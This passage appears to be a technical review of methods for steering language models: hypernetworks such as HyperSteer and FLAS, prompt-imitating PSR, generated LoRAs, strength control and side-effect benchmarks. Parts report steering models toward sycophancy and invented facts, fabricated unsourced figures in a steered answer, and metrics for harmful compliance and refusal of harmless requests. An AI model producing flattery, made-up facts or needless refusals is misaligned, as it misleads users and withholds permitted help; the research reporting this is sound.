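HyperSteer is on par with prompting only for instructions seen in training, although Sun and colleagues describe it as on par with prompting overall. On unseen instructions, the best variant reached 80% of prompting's score on the 2B model and 86% on the 9B model. The results on unseen instructions matter more, because a developer who already has 72 examples of a behaviour could train a vector on them instead.

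Still, HyperSteer's scores on unseen instructions are good for vectors that required no examples of the behaviour. They are close to those of the vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained with RePS, one concept at a time, which scored 0.606 and 0.892 at the same layer of the two models. The two methods were tested on different sets of concepts, but prompting scored nearly the same on both sets, so they are probably about equally hard.

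The variants also suggest that a good adjustment depends on the question as well as the instruction. On the 9B model, the unseen score was 0.633 for the instruction-only variant and 0.934 with cross-attention. Part of this gain may come from the instruction-only variant's different training objective and different way of setting the vector's length. Cross-attention scored 0.174 higher than the second variant, which reads the user's prompt as text, and this comparison is cleaner.

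More training instructions helped at every scale tested, from 9 up to almost 16,000, but each doubling added about the same amount, so going from 8,000 to 16,000 instructions helped about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Training took less compute per instruction as the number of instructions grew. Sun and colleagues' fitted curve levels off at about 88 trillion operations per instruction, compared with 666 trillion for one ReFT-r1 vector. At that rate, training on 16,000 instructions takes as much compute as training about 2,100 separate vectors. This is worthwhile for a company that needs thousands of behaviours but not for the shop, which needs two.

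HyperSteer is also hard to call lightweight. It outputs a single vector, but the network that produces that vector has about as many parameters as the model being steered.

### FLAS: several small steps for each token

HyperSteer adds the same vector to every token of an answer. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, describe a method called FLAS that moves each hidden state separately and in several steps. It learns a *flow*, a rule that gives a direction and speed of movement for every point in the space of hidden states. The program applies

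h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, kT/N, c)

for k = 0 up to N − 1. Here c is the instruction, v is the trained network's output, N is the number of steps (normally 3), and T is the total time, which serves as the strength. If v were always the same vector, the steps would add up to T times that vector, which is an ordinary shift.

The hidden states of the two customers' questions from earlier had formality values of 0.5 and 4. Suppose the flow pushes this value, h, towards 2 at a speed equal to the remaining distance, so v = 2 − h, and let T = 1.5. With three equal steps, the first value goes from 0.5 to 1.25, 1.63 and 1.81, and the second from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25. A single step of the full length would overshoot in both cases, to 2.75 and 1. In a trained flow, the direction can also change between steps, and Jin and colleagues found that the early steps pointed in quite different directions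 from the later ones.

The network that computes v is about the size of one extra layer. The frozen model's first two layers encode the instruction, and the network reads the result through cross-attention. On the 2B model, it has 98 million trained parameters, compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion. Training raises the probability of the example answers at randomly chosen values of T. It also penalises the network when the final steps for different instructions point the same way, because early in training the network can otherwise start producing the same direction for every instruction. Without the penalty, the unseen score on the 2B model fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

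On unseen instructions, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, but the evidence for this is much stronger on the 2B model. FLAS's scores come from 100 instructions, and a different set of 100 could easily have moved its 2B average by 0.03 or more, which is larger than its 0.022 lead on the 9B model.

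The comparison may also favour FLAS. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers, but allowed their own answers up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's limit. The extra length would help if the judge favours longer answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini, the judge, may also favour text that resembles the training answers, which it wrote. That would help any method trained on those answers, but not a prompted Gemma model. In a fairer test, FLAS may well keep its lead of 0.25 on the 2B model but could lose its lead of 0.022.

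When the flow took only one step, FLAS kept more than half of its advantage over HyperSteer, scoring 0.837 on the 2B model compared with HyperSteer's 0.608. Taking several steps therefore can't be the main reason for the advantage. The main reason may be that FLAS treats each token separately, since the total changes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29.

A high score doesn't make an answer trustworthy. When an instruction asked for numerical references, FLAS's answer about why city dwellers can't see the stars included "181,000 artificial lights" and other figures with no apparent source. The judge still gave the answer full marks for following the user's question.

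### PSR: imitating the effect of a prompt

If prompting works so well, one could measure how it changes the hidden states and copy that change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, run the same answer through the model twice, once with an instruction in the prompt and once without. The difference between the two runs' hidden states at a token is the adjustment the instruction makes there. They found that this difference is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a learned shift is equally strong at every token.

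Their method, *prompt steering replacement* (PSR), keeps a single direction z but computes the strength from each token's hidden state:

h → h + α max(w·h + b, 0) z

Training finds z, w and b, and the user sets α. If w·h + b is negative, the token gets no adjustment. One version of the training raises the probability of the example answers. Another minimises the squared difference between the adjusted hidden states and those the prompt produces, using only answers where the prompt worked.

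PSR turns a written instruction into an adjustment by using the frozen model's own response to the instruction as the training target. Unlike a hypernetwork, it needs a separate training run for each behaviour and takes no instruction as input when the model is in use. On AxBench, PSR at every layer scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, ahead of prompting on the same concepts.

Varying the strength by token explains only part of this. On the 9B model, a constant vector at every layer scored 0.757 when trained to make the answers likely and 1.053 when trained to imitate hidden states. Letting the strength vary added another 0.067. The training target mattered more than the form of the adjustment, although on the 2B model changing the target made almost no difference for constant vectors.

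The method does less well on instructions with a variable part. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested twelve types of formatting rule, five of which take an argument, such as the number of sections. A module trained for "include sections" cannot take that number as input, whereas a prompt or a hypernetwork can, at least in principle.

### Generating whole LoRA updates

Other hypernetworks output a LoRA update for many matrices at once. *Parametric Skills* (2026) gives the general form:

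Φ(s) = H(g(s))

Here s is the written description, g is a frozen network that turns it into a vector, and Φ(s) contains the A and B matrices for every layer. *Text-to-LoRA*, by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), works this way. Its hypernetwork can learn to reproduce existing LoRAs or learn directly from whether the adapted model gives the right answers. Charakorn and colleagues report on their conference poster that the second method generalises better to new tasks. It averaged 66.3%, compared with 61.8% for the first, according to The Decoder's news report *New method adapts language models without training*.

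For a rank-8 LoRA on Mistral-7B, Text-to-LoRA has to produce about 3.4 million numbers from one short description. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, reduce this to 512 by training one pair of matrices A and B for each place in the model and keeping them the same for all descriptions. The hypernetwork outputs only the multipliers between them:

ΔW = A diag(z) B

Each description can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse eight fixed directions per matrix, but can't add new ones. Abdalla and colleagues trained three systems on 479 tasks: this one, Text-to-LoRA, and an ordinary LoRA that took no description as input and was the same for every task. They then tested all three on ten benchmarks that weren't in the training data.

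| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.8 |
| Frozen model, description in the prompt | 60.6 |
| One LoRA for all tasks, no description | 65.4 |
| Zhyper | 65.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 66.4 |

The LoRA that was given no description achieved about 90% of Text-to-LoRA's gain over the frozen model. Abdalla and colleagues found no significant difference among the three trained methods. With only ten benchmarks, their test could have missed a small difference, but nearly all of the improvement seems to come from training on many tasks rather than from the instruction. Charakorn and colleagues found that descriptions of the wrong task lower the scores, which shows that the description affects the generator's output but not that the right description is much better than none.

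The description seems to matter more when different instructions call for different answers to the same question. Abdalla and colleagues trained Zhyper on Reddit posts from forums about particular countries, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about everyday culture. For countries absent from training, it scored 67.8%, compared with 64.9% for one LoRA trained on all the forums and 62.9% for a description in the prompt. But for countries in the training data, a version given only a code number for each country did as well as the version given descriptions, at about 70%, so the descriptions were useful mainly for new countries.

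These questions measure knowledge of a culture more than manner. A test of writing style is closer to the shop's case. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a hypernetwork generated LoRAs for authors it wasn't trained on. Its style score was 8.5 points above the zero-shot baseline, but its text was preferred in comparisons 1.9 points less often. The hypernetwork's input was a numerical summary of the author's writing, not an instruction.

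*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen model to read a text and a small additional network to turn the hidden states from all the model's layers into a LoRA. This takes 0.3 seconds. The LoRA is mostly meant to store facts. When Qwen3-8B answered questions about a passage, its score for overlap with the right answers was 23.2 with neither the passage nor a LoRA, 55.6 with the generated LoRA alone and 69.4 with the passage in the prompt. On another set of questions, where the relevant passage sat among irrelevant ones, the score with SHINE fell from 63.6 to 37.5 as the text grew to 2,000 tokens. With the text in the prompt, the score fell only from 86.8 to 84.9, so a generated LoRA can evidently lose much of the information in the text.

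*LatentSkill* (2026) applies the same design to *skills*, which are written procedures for an *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps. On ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the agent succeeded in 74.3% of familiar cases and 69.4% of unfamiliar ones with the generated LoRA, compared with 52.9% and 56.0% with the skill in its prompt. The hypernetwork had also learned from recordings of a stronger model playing the game, which the prompted agent had not. But this can't explain the whole difference, because an agent with a single LoRA trained on the same recordings, and the skill still in its prompt, succeeded in only 45.0% and 47.8%.

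### An instruction unlike any in training

In these tests, "unseen" usually means a new item of a familiar kind. Each AxBench instruction specifies something to include, and the held-out instructions are a random sample from the same collection. LatentSkill's final training stage covered only five ALFWorld skills, and ALFWorld's unseen cases have new rooms but no new skills.

The shop might instead write, "Be formal, but don't sound like a lawyer." This instruction contains a prohibition, which no AxBench instruction does. A generator that has learned only to include whatever an instruction mentions could respond by adding legal language. This is a guess, and although it would be easy to test, none of these papers reports doing so. A prompted model is better prepared for this request because its pretraining and instruction tuning included many prohibitions.

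Existing evidence suggests that these modules perform worse the more an instruction differs from their training data. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA's results depend on how closely a new task matches the training tasks, and that vague task descriptions make the results worse. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts before it outperformed prompting on the 2B model. In a small test of HyperSteer with ten concepts, increasing the hypernetwork from 2 to 20 layers raised the score by 0.026 on seen instructions and 0.074 on unseen ones, so interpreting new instructions may require a more capable hypernetwork.

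Zhyper scored 69% for Oceania, a region absent from training, while the single LoRA that read no description scored 77%. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that Oceania was harder because its culture differs more from those of the training regions. However, the percentages fit a set of only 26 questions, which would make the gap two answers. For North America, also absent from training, Zhyper led by 72% to 68%.

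A more informative experiment would test the module on kinds of instruction it wasn't trained on, for example by training on topics and testing on tone, format and prohibitions. It would also run the module with an irrelevant instruction. Without that comparison, as with Text-to-LoRA, an improvement that any instruction would have produced can be mistaken for an ability to follow the given instruction.

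### Compared with leaving the instruction in the prompt

A generated adjustment can shorten the context. LatentSkill reduced the number of prompt tokens processed per step by 64% on ALFWorld, because the agent no longer had to reread a long skill at every step. The shop would save almost nothing, since "Answer in formal English" is only a few tokens long, and it might lose time. In Jin and colleagues' measurements on the 2B model, processing the prompt took 3.5 times as long with HyperSteer, and generating each new token took 1.5 times as long with FLAS. A program can store a generated LoRA and reuse it, but the best version of HyperSteer has to produce a new vector for each question.

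An adjustment may also last longer than an instruction, because it can act on every token, while a model may lose track of an instruction in a long conversation. This argument is reasonable, but AxBench tests only one short answer at a time. In SHINE's tests over 15 questions in a row, performance declined as the conversation went on, so an adjustment can act on every token and still have less effect later. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the conversation's growing length, which they hadn't trained the system to handle.

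Generated adjustments also come with a strength setting, which a written instruction lacks.

The main loss from replacing a prompt with a module is readability. Anyone can read a prompt and see what the model received. A module's written instruction is also readable, and *vSFT* (2026) counts it as an advantage that people can store and edit adapters as text, but that text shows what somebody requested, not what the hypernetwork produced. HyperSteer doesn't even have a single vector to inspect for each instruction, because the vectors vary with the user's prompt, with an average cosine of about 0.8. *LatentSkill* presents reduced exposure as a benefit because it keeps a company's procedures out of the prompt, but this also makes it harder to find out why a model misbehaved.

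A hypernetwork also adds a step at which an instruction can fail. If a prompted model misunderstands, the developer can reword the prompt. The developer can reword an instruction to a hypernetwork too, but the failure might come from how the hypernetwork interpreted the instruction, from the adjustment it produced, or from how the frozen model responded. The hypernetwork also works with only one frozen model, so changing the model means training the hypernetwork again. Jin and colleagues point out that prompting takes preparation too, because in AxBench a stronger model had to write each prompt. But that takes one request per concept rather than a million example answers.

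Developers can combine the two. Heyman and Vandeputte tested a single-layer PSR on formatting rules, with and without the instruction in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the rule.

| Model | Prompt | PSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 |

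Combining a prompt with an adjustment did best on every model, although the answers became somewhat less coherent. If the aim is only to get the behaviour, an adjustment may be more useful added to a prompt than used instead of one. The prompt can also supply details that a fixed adjustment can't, such as how many sections to write.

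## Whether the strength of the effect can be set

Almost every adjustment comes with a number that multiplies it, and a developer can set that number to any value. *Graded control* means that the behaviour follows the number. Let s(λ, x) be the average score of many answers to question x at strength λ. Graded control requires that

- s(λ, x) rises steadily with λ,
- the change s(λ, x) − s(0, x) is about the same for every x, and
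- the developer knows the range of λ over which this holds and the answers stay usable.

If the shop raises its formality setting from 0.4 to 0.6, answers should become somewhat more formal, by about the same amount for complaints as for refund questions. The shop should also know at what setting the answers become incoherent.

Adjusting λ gradually doesn't guarantee that the answers change gradually. The probabilities of the next token change smoothly with λ, but the program draws whole tokens, and a different token near the start can change the rest of the answer. Even when the average changes smoothly, individual answers may not. If formality averages 50 out of 100, every answer may score 50, or half may read like contracts and half like text messages.

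### Why equal steps have unequal effects

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which the program adds an extracted vector just before the final step that produces probabilities. There, strength λ changes the probability of a token z in proportion to

p₀(z) · e^(λM(z))

where p₀(z) is the original probability and M(z) measures how strongly the vector favours z. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average of M, and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. The average itself rises with λ.

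Suppose the shop's model can start an answer with one of three words, and the vector favours them by 0, 1 and 3.

| Strength | "Sure" (M = 0) | "Yes" (M = 1) | "Certainly" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% |

As steering strength increases, "Yes" becomes more likely and then less likely. "Certainly" gains 14 points from the first step, 57 from the second and 25 from the third. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, as it does for "Yes", while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

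The same setting also has different effects on different questions. If the probabilities for another question had started at 10% for "Certainly" and 81% for "Sure", strength 1 would have raised "Certainly" to 66% instead of 15%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the strength to the prompt.

They also tested real language models, sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength. A model judge marked whether each answer contained the concept. The share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. Because the judge could only answer yes or no, a smooth curve shows that more answers contain the concept as strength increases, but not whether any answer contains a mild version of it. At very large strengths, the added vector outweighs the hidden state so much that the output no longer depends on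 the question.

### LARA's sweep and scaled LoRAs

Ekin and colleagues varied the strength of their trained LARA modules and measured perplexity on held-out code, both for the version with six modules and for one with a single module at a middle layer.

| Strength | Six modules | One module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
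| 3 | 219 | 5.51 |

Between strengths 0 and 1, the effect grows smoothly but far from evenly. On the logarithmic scale, half strength already gives 86% of the improvement with six modules and 82% with one. At strength 2, the six modules make the model worse at predicting code than it was with no adjustment, while the single module does so only at about strength 3. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the overshoot accumulates from one module to the next, but say they cannot fully explain it. A developer who expects users to turn the setting up might prefer the single module, even though it fits the code slightly less well at strength 1.

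They also caution that perplexity measures fit, and they don't claim that a setting of 0.5 gives a separately useful behaviour. The caution is justified, because perplexity can improve well before the answers noticeably change. In the three-word example, the log probability of "Certainly" has made 59% of its total gain at strength 1, but the model still says the word only 15% of the time.

A developer can scale an unmerged LoRA in the same way, and one who merged it but kept the original weights can merge it again at half strength. *LatentSkill* reports results at nine strengths from 0 to 1.2 for the LoRAs that its hypernetwork generates. On familiar household tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 43.6% at strength 0 to 74.3% at 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. On unfamiliar ones, it rose from 47.0% to 70.9% at 0.5, then fell to 8.2% at 1.2. The agent therefore did far worse at 1.2 than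 with no LoRA. Both peaks were also well below 1, the strength at which the generated LoRA is used without rescaling. The paper gives the same 74.3% as its main result on familiar tasks, so that result probably benefits from a strength chosen on the test cases.

The best strength differed between tasks. On unfamiliar cases, using 0.6 throughout lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points on heating tasks, 18 on tasks with two objects and 13 on cleaning tasks, compared with the best strength for each. These gaps are uncertain because they amount to only five, three and four cases, but they suggest that one setting doesn't suit every input. Task success is also a poor test of graded control, since nobody wants an agent to be only moderately good at a task.

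### The usable range around a trained shift

Gröger and colleagues measured behaviour directly while changing the size of the learned shift vectors for their nine behaviours on 18 models. At least 90% of the behavioural gain remained between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained size, and at least half remained between 0.61 and 1.86 times.

A developer can use this range to judge how precisely to set the strength for the full behaviour. The scores on the four traits (French, pirate persona, grumpy critic and bullet points) are better evidence of whether a weaker setting gives a weaker version of the behaviour.

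| Size relative to the trained vector | Average score | Share of the trained score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.434 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.140 | 32% |
| 4 | −0.011 | −3% |

Half the strength gave less than a fifth of the effect, whereas in LARA's sweep it gave more than four fifths of the improvement in fit. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but we would expect this contrast if tokens must become quite likely before they show up in answers. Gröger and colleagues also found that, at half size or less, the shifted hidden states stayed about as close to the frozen model's usual states as those states are to each other. At full size, they were about 1.5 times as far away.

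The score may miss some mild behaviour because it measures how close the wording is to a full-strength reference answer. An answer with one "arr" in it may score almost nothing. Also, a trait such as answering in French has no obvious halfway point.

The range also depends on the behaviour, so a developer can't assume that the range for one behaviour applies to another. At twice the trained size, bullet points kept 58% of their score and French kept 35%, while the pirate and the critic scored worse than with no adjustment. On 12 kinds of formatting instruction that a program can check, the adjustment kept at least 90% of its gain only between 0.92 and 1.05 times the trained size.

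The effect also depends on the vector's direction. Gröger and colleagues rotated the vectors without changing their length, and the vectors kept 90% of their gain when rotated by up to 34 degrees. A vector rotated by an angle θ keeps cos θ of its length along the trained direction, and cos 34° is 0.83, close to the lower limit of 0.80 in the results for size. Rotating the vector therefore acts mostly like shrinking it. Consistent with this, a vector rotated by 45 degrees worked slightly better at twice the trained size than at the trained size.

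That explanation fails when the vector turns toward another behaviour's vector, because a small error in a direction the model uses can do more damage than a large error in a direction it hardly uses. On the four traits, the limit was 31 degrees toward a random direction but only 13 degrees toward another trait. At 13 degrees, the vector keeps 97% of its original push, so the damage must come from the other trait, whose component is about 22% of the vector's length.

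### Choosing the strength after training

The useful strength varies, so developers usually search for it after making the vector. In AxBench, stronger steering brought more of the concept into the answers but made them follow the instruction less well, so the overall score peaked at an intermediate strength. Finding and testing the best strength took 140 judged answers per concept.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a more systematic search. The developer first finds the largest strength that can be used before the output visibly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens take nearly all the probability. Up to that strength, the developer picks the setting that makes the concept appear most while keeping the loss on ordinary text below a chosen limit. In their simplified model, that loss grows with the square of the strength near zero, so very small strengths increase it only slightly.

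Excluding settings that produce poor text can make a strength control look better than it would to a user who doesn't know about the limit. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that three personality traits rose steadily with strength, but only after excluding every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%. This is a fair way to find a usable range, as long as the slider given to users stops at the same limit.

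Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, avoid the search by learning the strength during training. The adjustment is the usual h + αv, but gradient descent now changes the number α as well as the vector v. This adds nothing to what the adjustment can do, because αv is still a single vector. It changes how training proceeds. In one step the added vector changes by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

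and training works well only if each of these terms is neither negligible nor explosive. Bao and colleagues derive how this depends on the width n of the residual stream. The entries of v should start at around 1/√n and α at around √n, and the faster one of them learns, the slower the other must. With a width of 2,500, for example, the entries start near 0.02 and α near 50, each multiplied by a constant that the developer has to tune. That tuning happens once for a given layer of a model and then serves every vector trained there.

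Their second change is to apply the vector to only a few prompt tokens, typically the first two and last two. They call the result *PrOSV*, for prompt-only steering vector. The vector affects the answer only through the keys and values stored for those tokens. The table gives AxBench scores for vectors trained with a preference objective.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
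| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector on every token, strength chosen afterwards | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Vector on every token, trained strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Training the steering strength worked about as well as searching for it, which spares anyone who needs hundreds of vectors a lot of searching. When the objective was plain imitation, training did better than searching on all three models, by 0.03 to 0.12. PrOSV scored higher still, although its lead over prompting on the 32-billion-parameter model is only 0.042 and was measured on 100 concepts.

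However, the trained strength doesn't suit every prompt equally. Prompts in the development set averaged about 13 to 21 tokens. On mathematics prompts of about 1,000 tokens, PrOSV had a steering score of 0.39 on the 2B model, while a vector applied to every token scored 0.70. On the 32B model, PrOSV scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90. So for small models, a strength learned on short prompts may be too weak for long ones.

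Learning α doesn't provide graded control either. It finds one good setting for the full behaviour, so a shop that wants mild formality still doesn't know which setting to use. Bao and colleagues tried weaker settings, at 80% and 50%, only for the vectors that act on every token, and they did so to study contrary instructions, not intermediate behaviour.

### Asking for a particular intensity

People can ask for an intensity in words, such as "a little bit angry" or "very angry". *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) describes an early test of such phrases, alongside extracted vectors at different strengths. Numbers in prompts seem to work badly. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) asked models to be, for example, 70% extraverted, then gave them a personality questionnaire based on the Myers-Briggs types. Qwen3-14B missed the requested percentage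 by an average of 23 points with one style of prompt and 24 with another. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that always scored 50% would miss by 25 points on average.

Their own method uses the course of training as a scale. They trained a LoRA to express a trait and saved a copy after every step, so that early copies express the trait weakly and later ones more strongly. A small network then learned which mixture of copies comes closest to a requested percentage:

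Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_NΔ_N

Each Δ is a saved LoRA, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1.

| Method on Qwen3-14B | Average error | Correlation with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt, better of two styles | 23.3 | 0.08 |
| One weight difference, scaled | 11.4 | 0.62 |
| Nearest saved LoRA | 10.2 | 0.69 |
| Learned mixture | 6.8 | 0.88 |

All three methods that change the weights beat the prompts by a wide margin. The mixture's lead over the other two is less certain, because Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire to train the mixing network and to test it. The percentage is also an odd measure of intensity, because it is the trait's share of all the points scored on either side, and neutral answers score nothing. A model that is neutral on 49 questions and mildly agrees with one extraverted statement counts as 100% extraverted. So the method controls which way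 the answers lean, but we can't tell from the percentage how extraverted the model would sound in conversation.

A user can also adjust intensity without changing hidden states directly. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny", into sliders that directly change the next-token probabilities. In a study with 12 participants, people came closer to a target style with the sliders than with prompts alone. The sliders need no training for each attribute, so they are a natural alternative to a learned shift for the shop's purposes.

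The most careful test of requested intensity is in *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained FLAS, the method that moves hidden states in several small steps, on answers that expressed seven traits, such as sycophancy, humour and rudeness, but had no intensity labels. They then measured each trait at 13 strengths on ten questions, with a model judge scoring each answer from 0 to 100. They fitted a rising curve to the average scores and used it to find the smallest strength that reaches a requested score. For example, if the curve gave 52 at strength 1.25 and 64 at 1.5, a request for 60 would use 1.42. The fitting method always produces a curve that never falls, so the evidence that the effect rises steadily comes from ten new questions, not from the curve.

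| Model | Targets within the curve's range | Average error | Within range and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 13 |

The targets were 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait, so always scoring 50 would give an average error of 20. By that standard, control is good for targets within the method's range. Some targets are out of range because they lie beyond the strongest effect the method produces or below what the frozen model already does. For optimism, only one of the four targets was within range on each model. Gemma has the lowest error partly because half of its targets were excluded. The averages also hide some large misses. For example, when the target for making things up was 80, Qwen scored 61.

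Most of the accuracy may come from the measured curve rather than from FLAS. When Jin and colleagues fitted curves to a difference-of-means vector in the same way, ratings from three further judges showed no significant difference in accuracy on 17 shared targets, though the judges rated the FLAS answers as more coherent. Developers with simpler adjustments can therefore calibrate them with the same procedure. The study didn't test asking for the intensity in the prompt.

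A strength setting can't be interpreted without a curve showing the score that each strength produces. A sycophancy score of 40 required a strength of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. After further training of the Qwen version, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. The retrained version reached 80 at only 1.18, so keeping the old setting of 1.49 would probably have produced far more sycophancy than intended. A developer therefore has to measure the curve again whenever the fine-tuned adjustment changes.

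All these scores are averages over questions and answers, and a single answer can score far from the average. Jin and colleagues show what Llama wrote when a user blamed smartphones for people's inability to cope with boredom. At requested strengths of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the four answers had sycophancy scores of 15, 83, 86 and 84. The averages for the same requests were 10, 38, 61 and 78, almost exactly what smooth control should produce. The researchers chose their examples for readability, so the examples don't show how common such jumps are. Reporting the spread of individual scores at each setting would show this, and it matters because users read individual answers.

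## What else changes when a behaviour is steered

An adjustment can produce the right amount of the intended behaviour and still lack specificity because it also changes other things. Developers can't check for every unintended change, or *side effect*, so they have to decide which ones to look for.

*General damage* makes the text less fluent, or makes the model worse at facts and arithmetic. *Linked traits* change together, as when more formal answers also become longer and colder. *Broad misconduct* can come from training on narrow data. If the shop's example answers talked customers out of refunds they were owed, the model might start giving harmful advice on other subjects. A test for one of these problems can miss the others. For example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice may still be good at arithmetic.

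### Invented facts before broken text

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models that were summarising chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used extracted vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, at strengths from −5 to 5. Every model's summaries became substantially worse at strengths above 2 or below −2.

As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, then repeated words associated with the vector. A fluency score would detect the repetition but not the invented facts, because those answers still read well. For example, a model that a shop has steered towards cheerfulness might promise customers a discount that doesn't exist.

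Sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors did. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but it gave weaker control than the vectors did in small models and about the same in larger ones.

### SteerScope: 23 methods on the same tests

Braun and colleagues tested only one kind of vector, whereas *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) compares 23 methods with a test suite called SteerScope. Four of the methods are baselines: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The rest are forms of *activation steering*, which changes hidden states while the model runs. They include extracted vectors, trained adjustments such as LoReFT and PSR, and the two hypernetwork methods, HyperSteer and FLAS. The paper tests the methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench's 500 concepts for all of them except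 full fine-tuning, which covers only 20.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is efficacy, measured by AxBench's concept score. Three concern other languages and the training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the question, scored as in AxBench
- general knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics and obedience to checkable instructions
- truthfulness, and social bias in questions with and without enough information to answer
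- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

To combine these, the researchers express each change as a share of the metric's range:

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

They reverse the sign for metrics where lower is better, so a positive d always means the model got worse. The *composite side effect* is the plain average of the eleven d's. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, its d is 0.2, and if nothing else changes, the composite is 0.2/11, or about 0.02. A composite of 0.12 is therefore a lot of damage, equivalent to losing 12 points out of 100 on every test.

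For each method with a strength setting, the composite side effect can be plotted as a curve against efficacy, and it generally rises as efficacy does. On both models, no activation-steering method at any strength produced both more of the concept and a smaller composite side effect than prompting. This was a demanding test for prompting, because it had only one point on the graph, while most of the other methods had 14 strengths at which they could have beaten it.

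PSR applied at every layer, which SteerScope calls A-PSR, produced more of the concept than prompting did. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A developer who needs the concept to appear more often than a prompt can manage may accept these side effects, since a prompt has no strength setting to increase.

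The table shows part of the comparison, for 50 text concepts with English questions on the 9B model. Each method runs at the strength with the best overall AxBench score.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
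| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Prompt written by a stronger model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Learned shift, imitation | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The prompt that performed best in SteerScope's main result was written by a stronger model. A one-sentence prompt that told the model to include the concept whether or not it made sense brought out the concept most strongly, but the answers' relevance fell by half a point. So prompts have side effects too, and their wording matters a great deal.

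AxBench's concepts often have nothing to do with the question, so some loss of relevance is part of the task. An answer can change in formality without going off topic, so the shop might lose less relevance than these figures suggest.

The fluency and relevance scores, the only ones AxBench had, also miss much of the damage. For A-PSR on the 9B model, the table shows losses of 0.10 and 0.05 of the range on these two scores. For the average loss across all eleven metrics to reach 0.12, the other nine must have worsened by an average of about a tenth of their range or more. This estimate is rough because the table covers 50 concepts, while the composite draws on up to 500.

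Trained adjustments generally had better trade-offs than extracted vectors. In the table, the difference of means reduced relevance about as much as LoReFT did, but achieved less than 40% of the gain. The researchers suggest that gradient training helps because it takes account of the text the model produces, whereas extracting a vector does not constrain its effect on the output.

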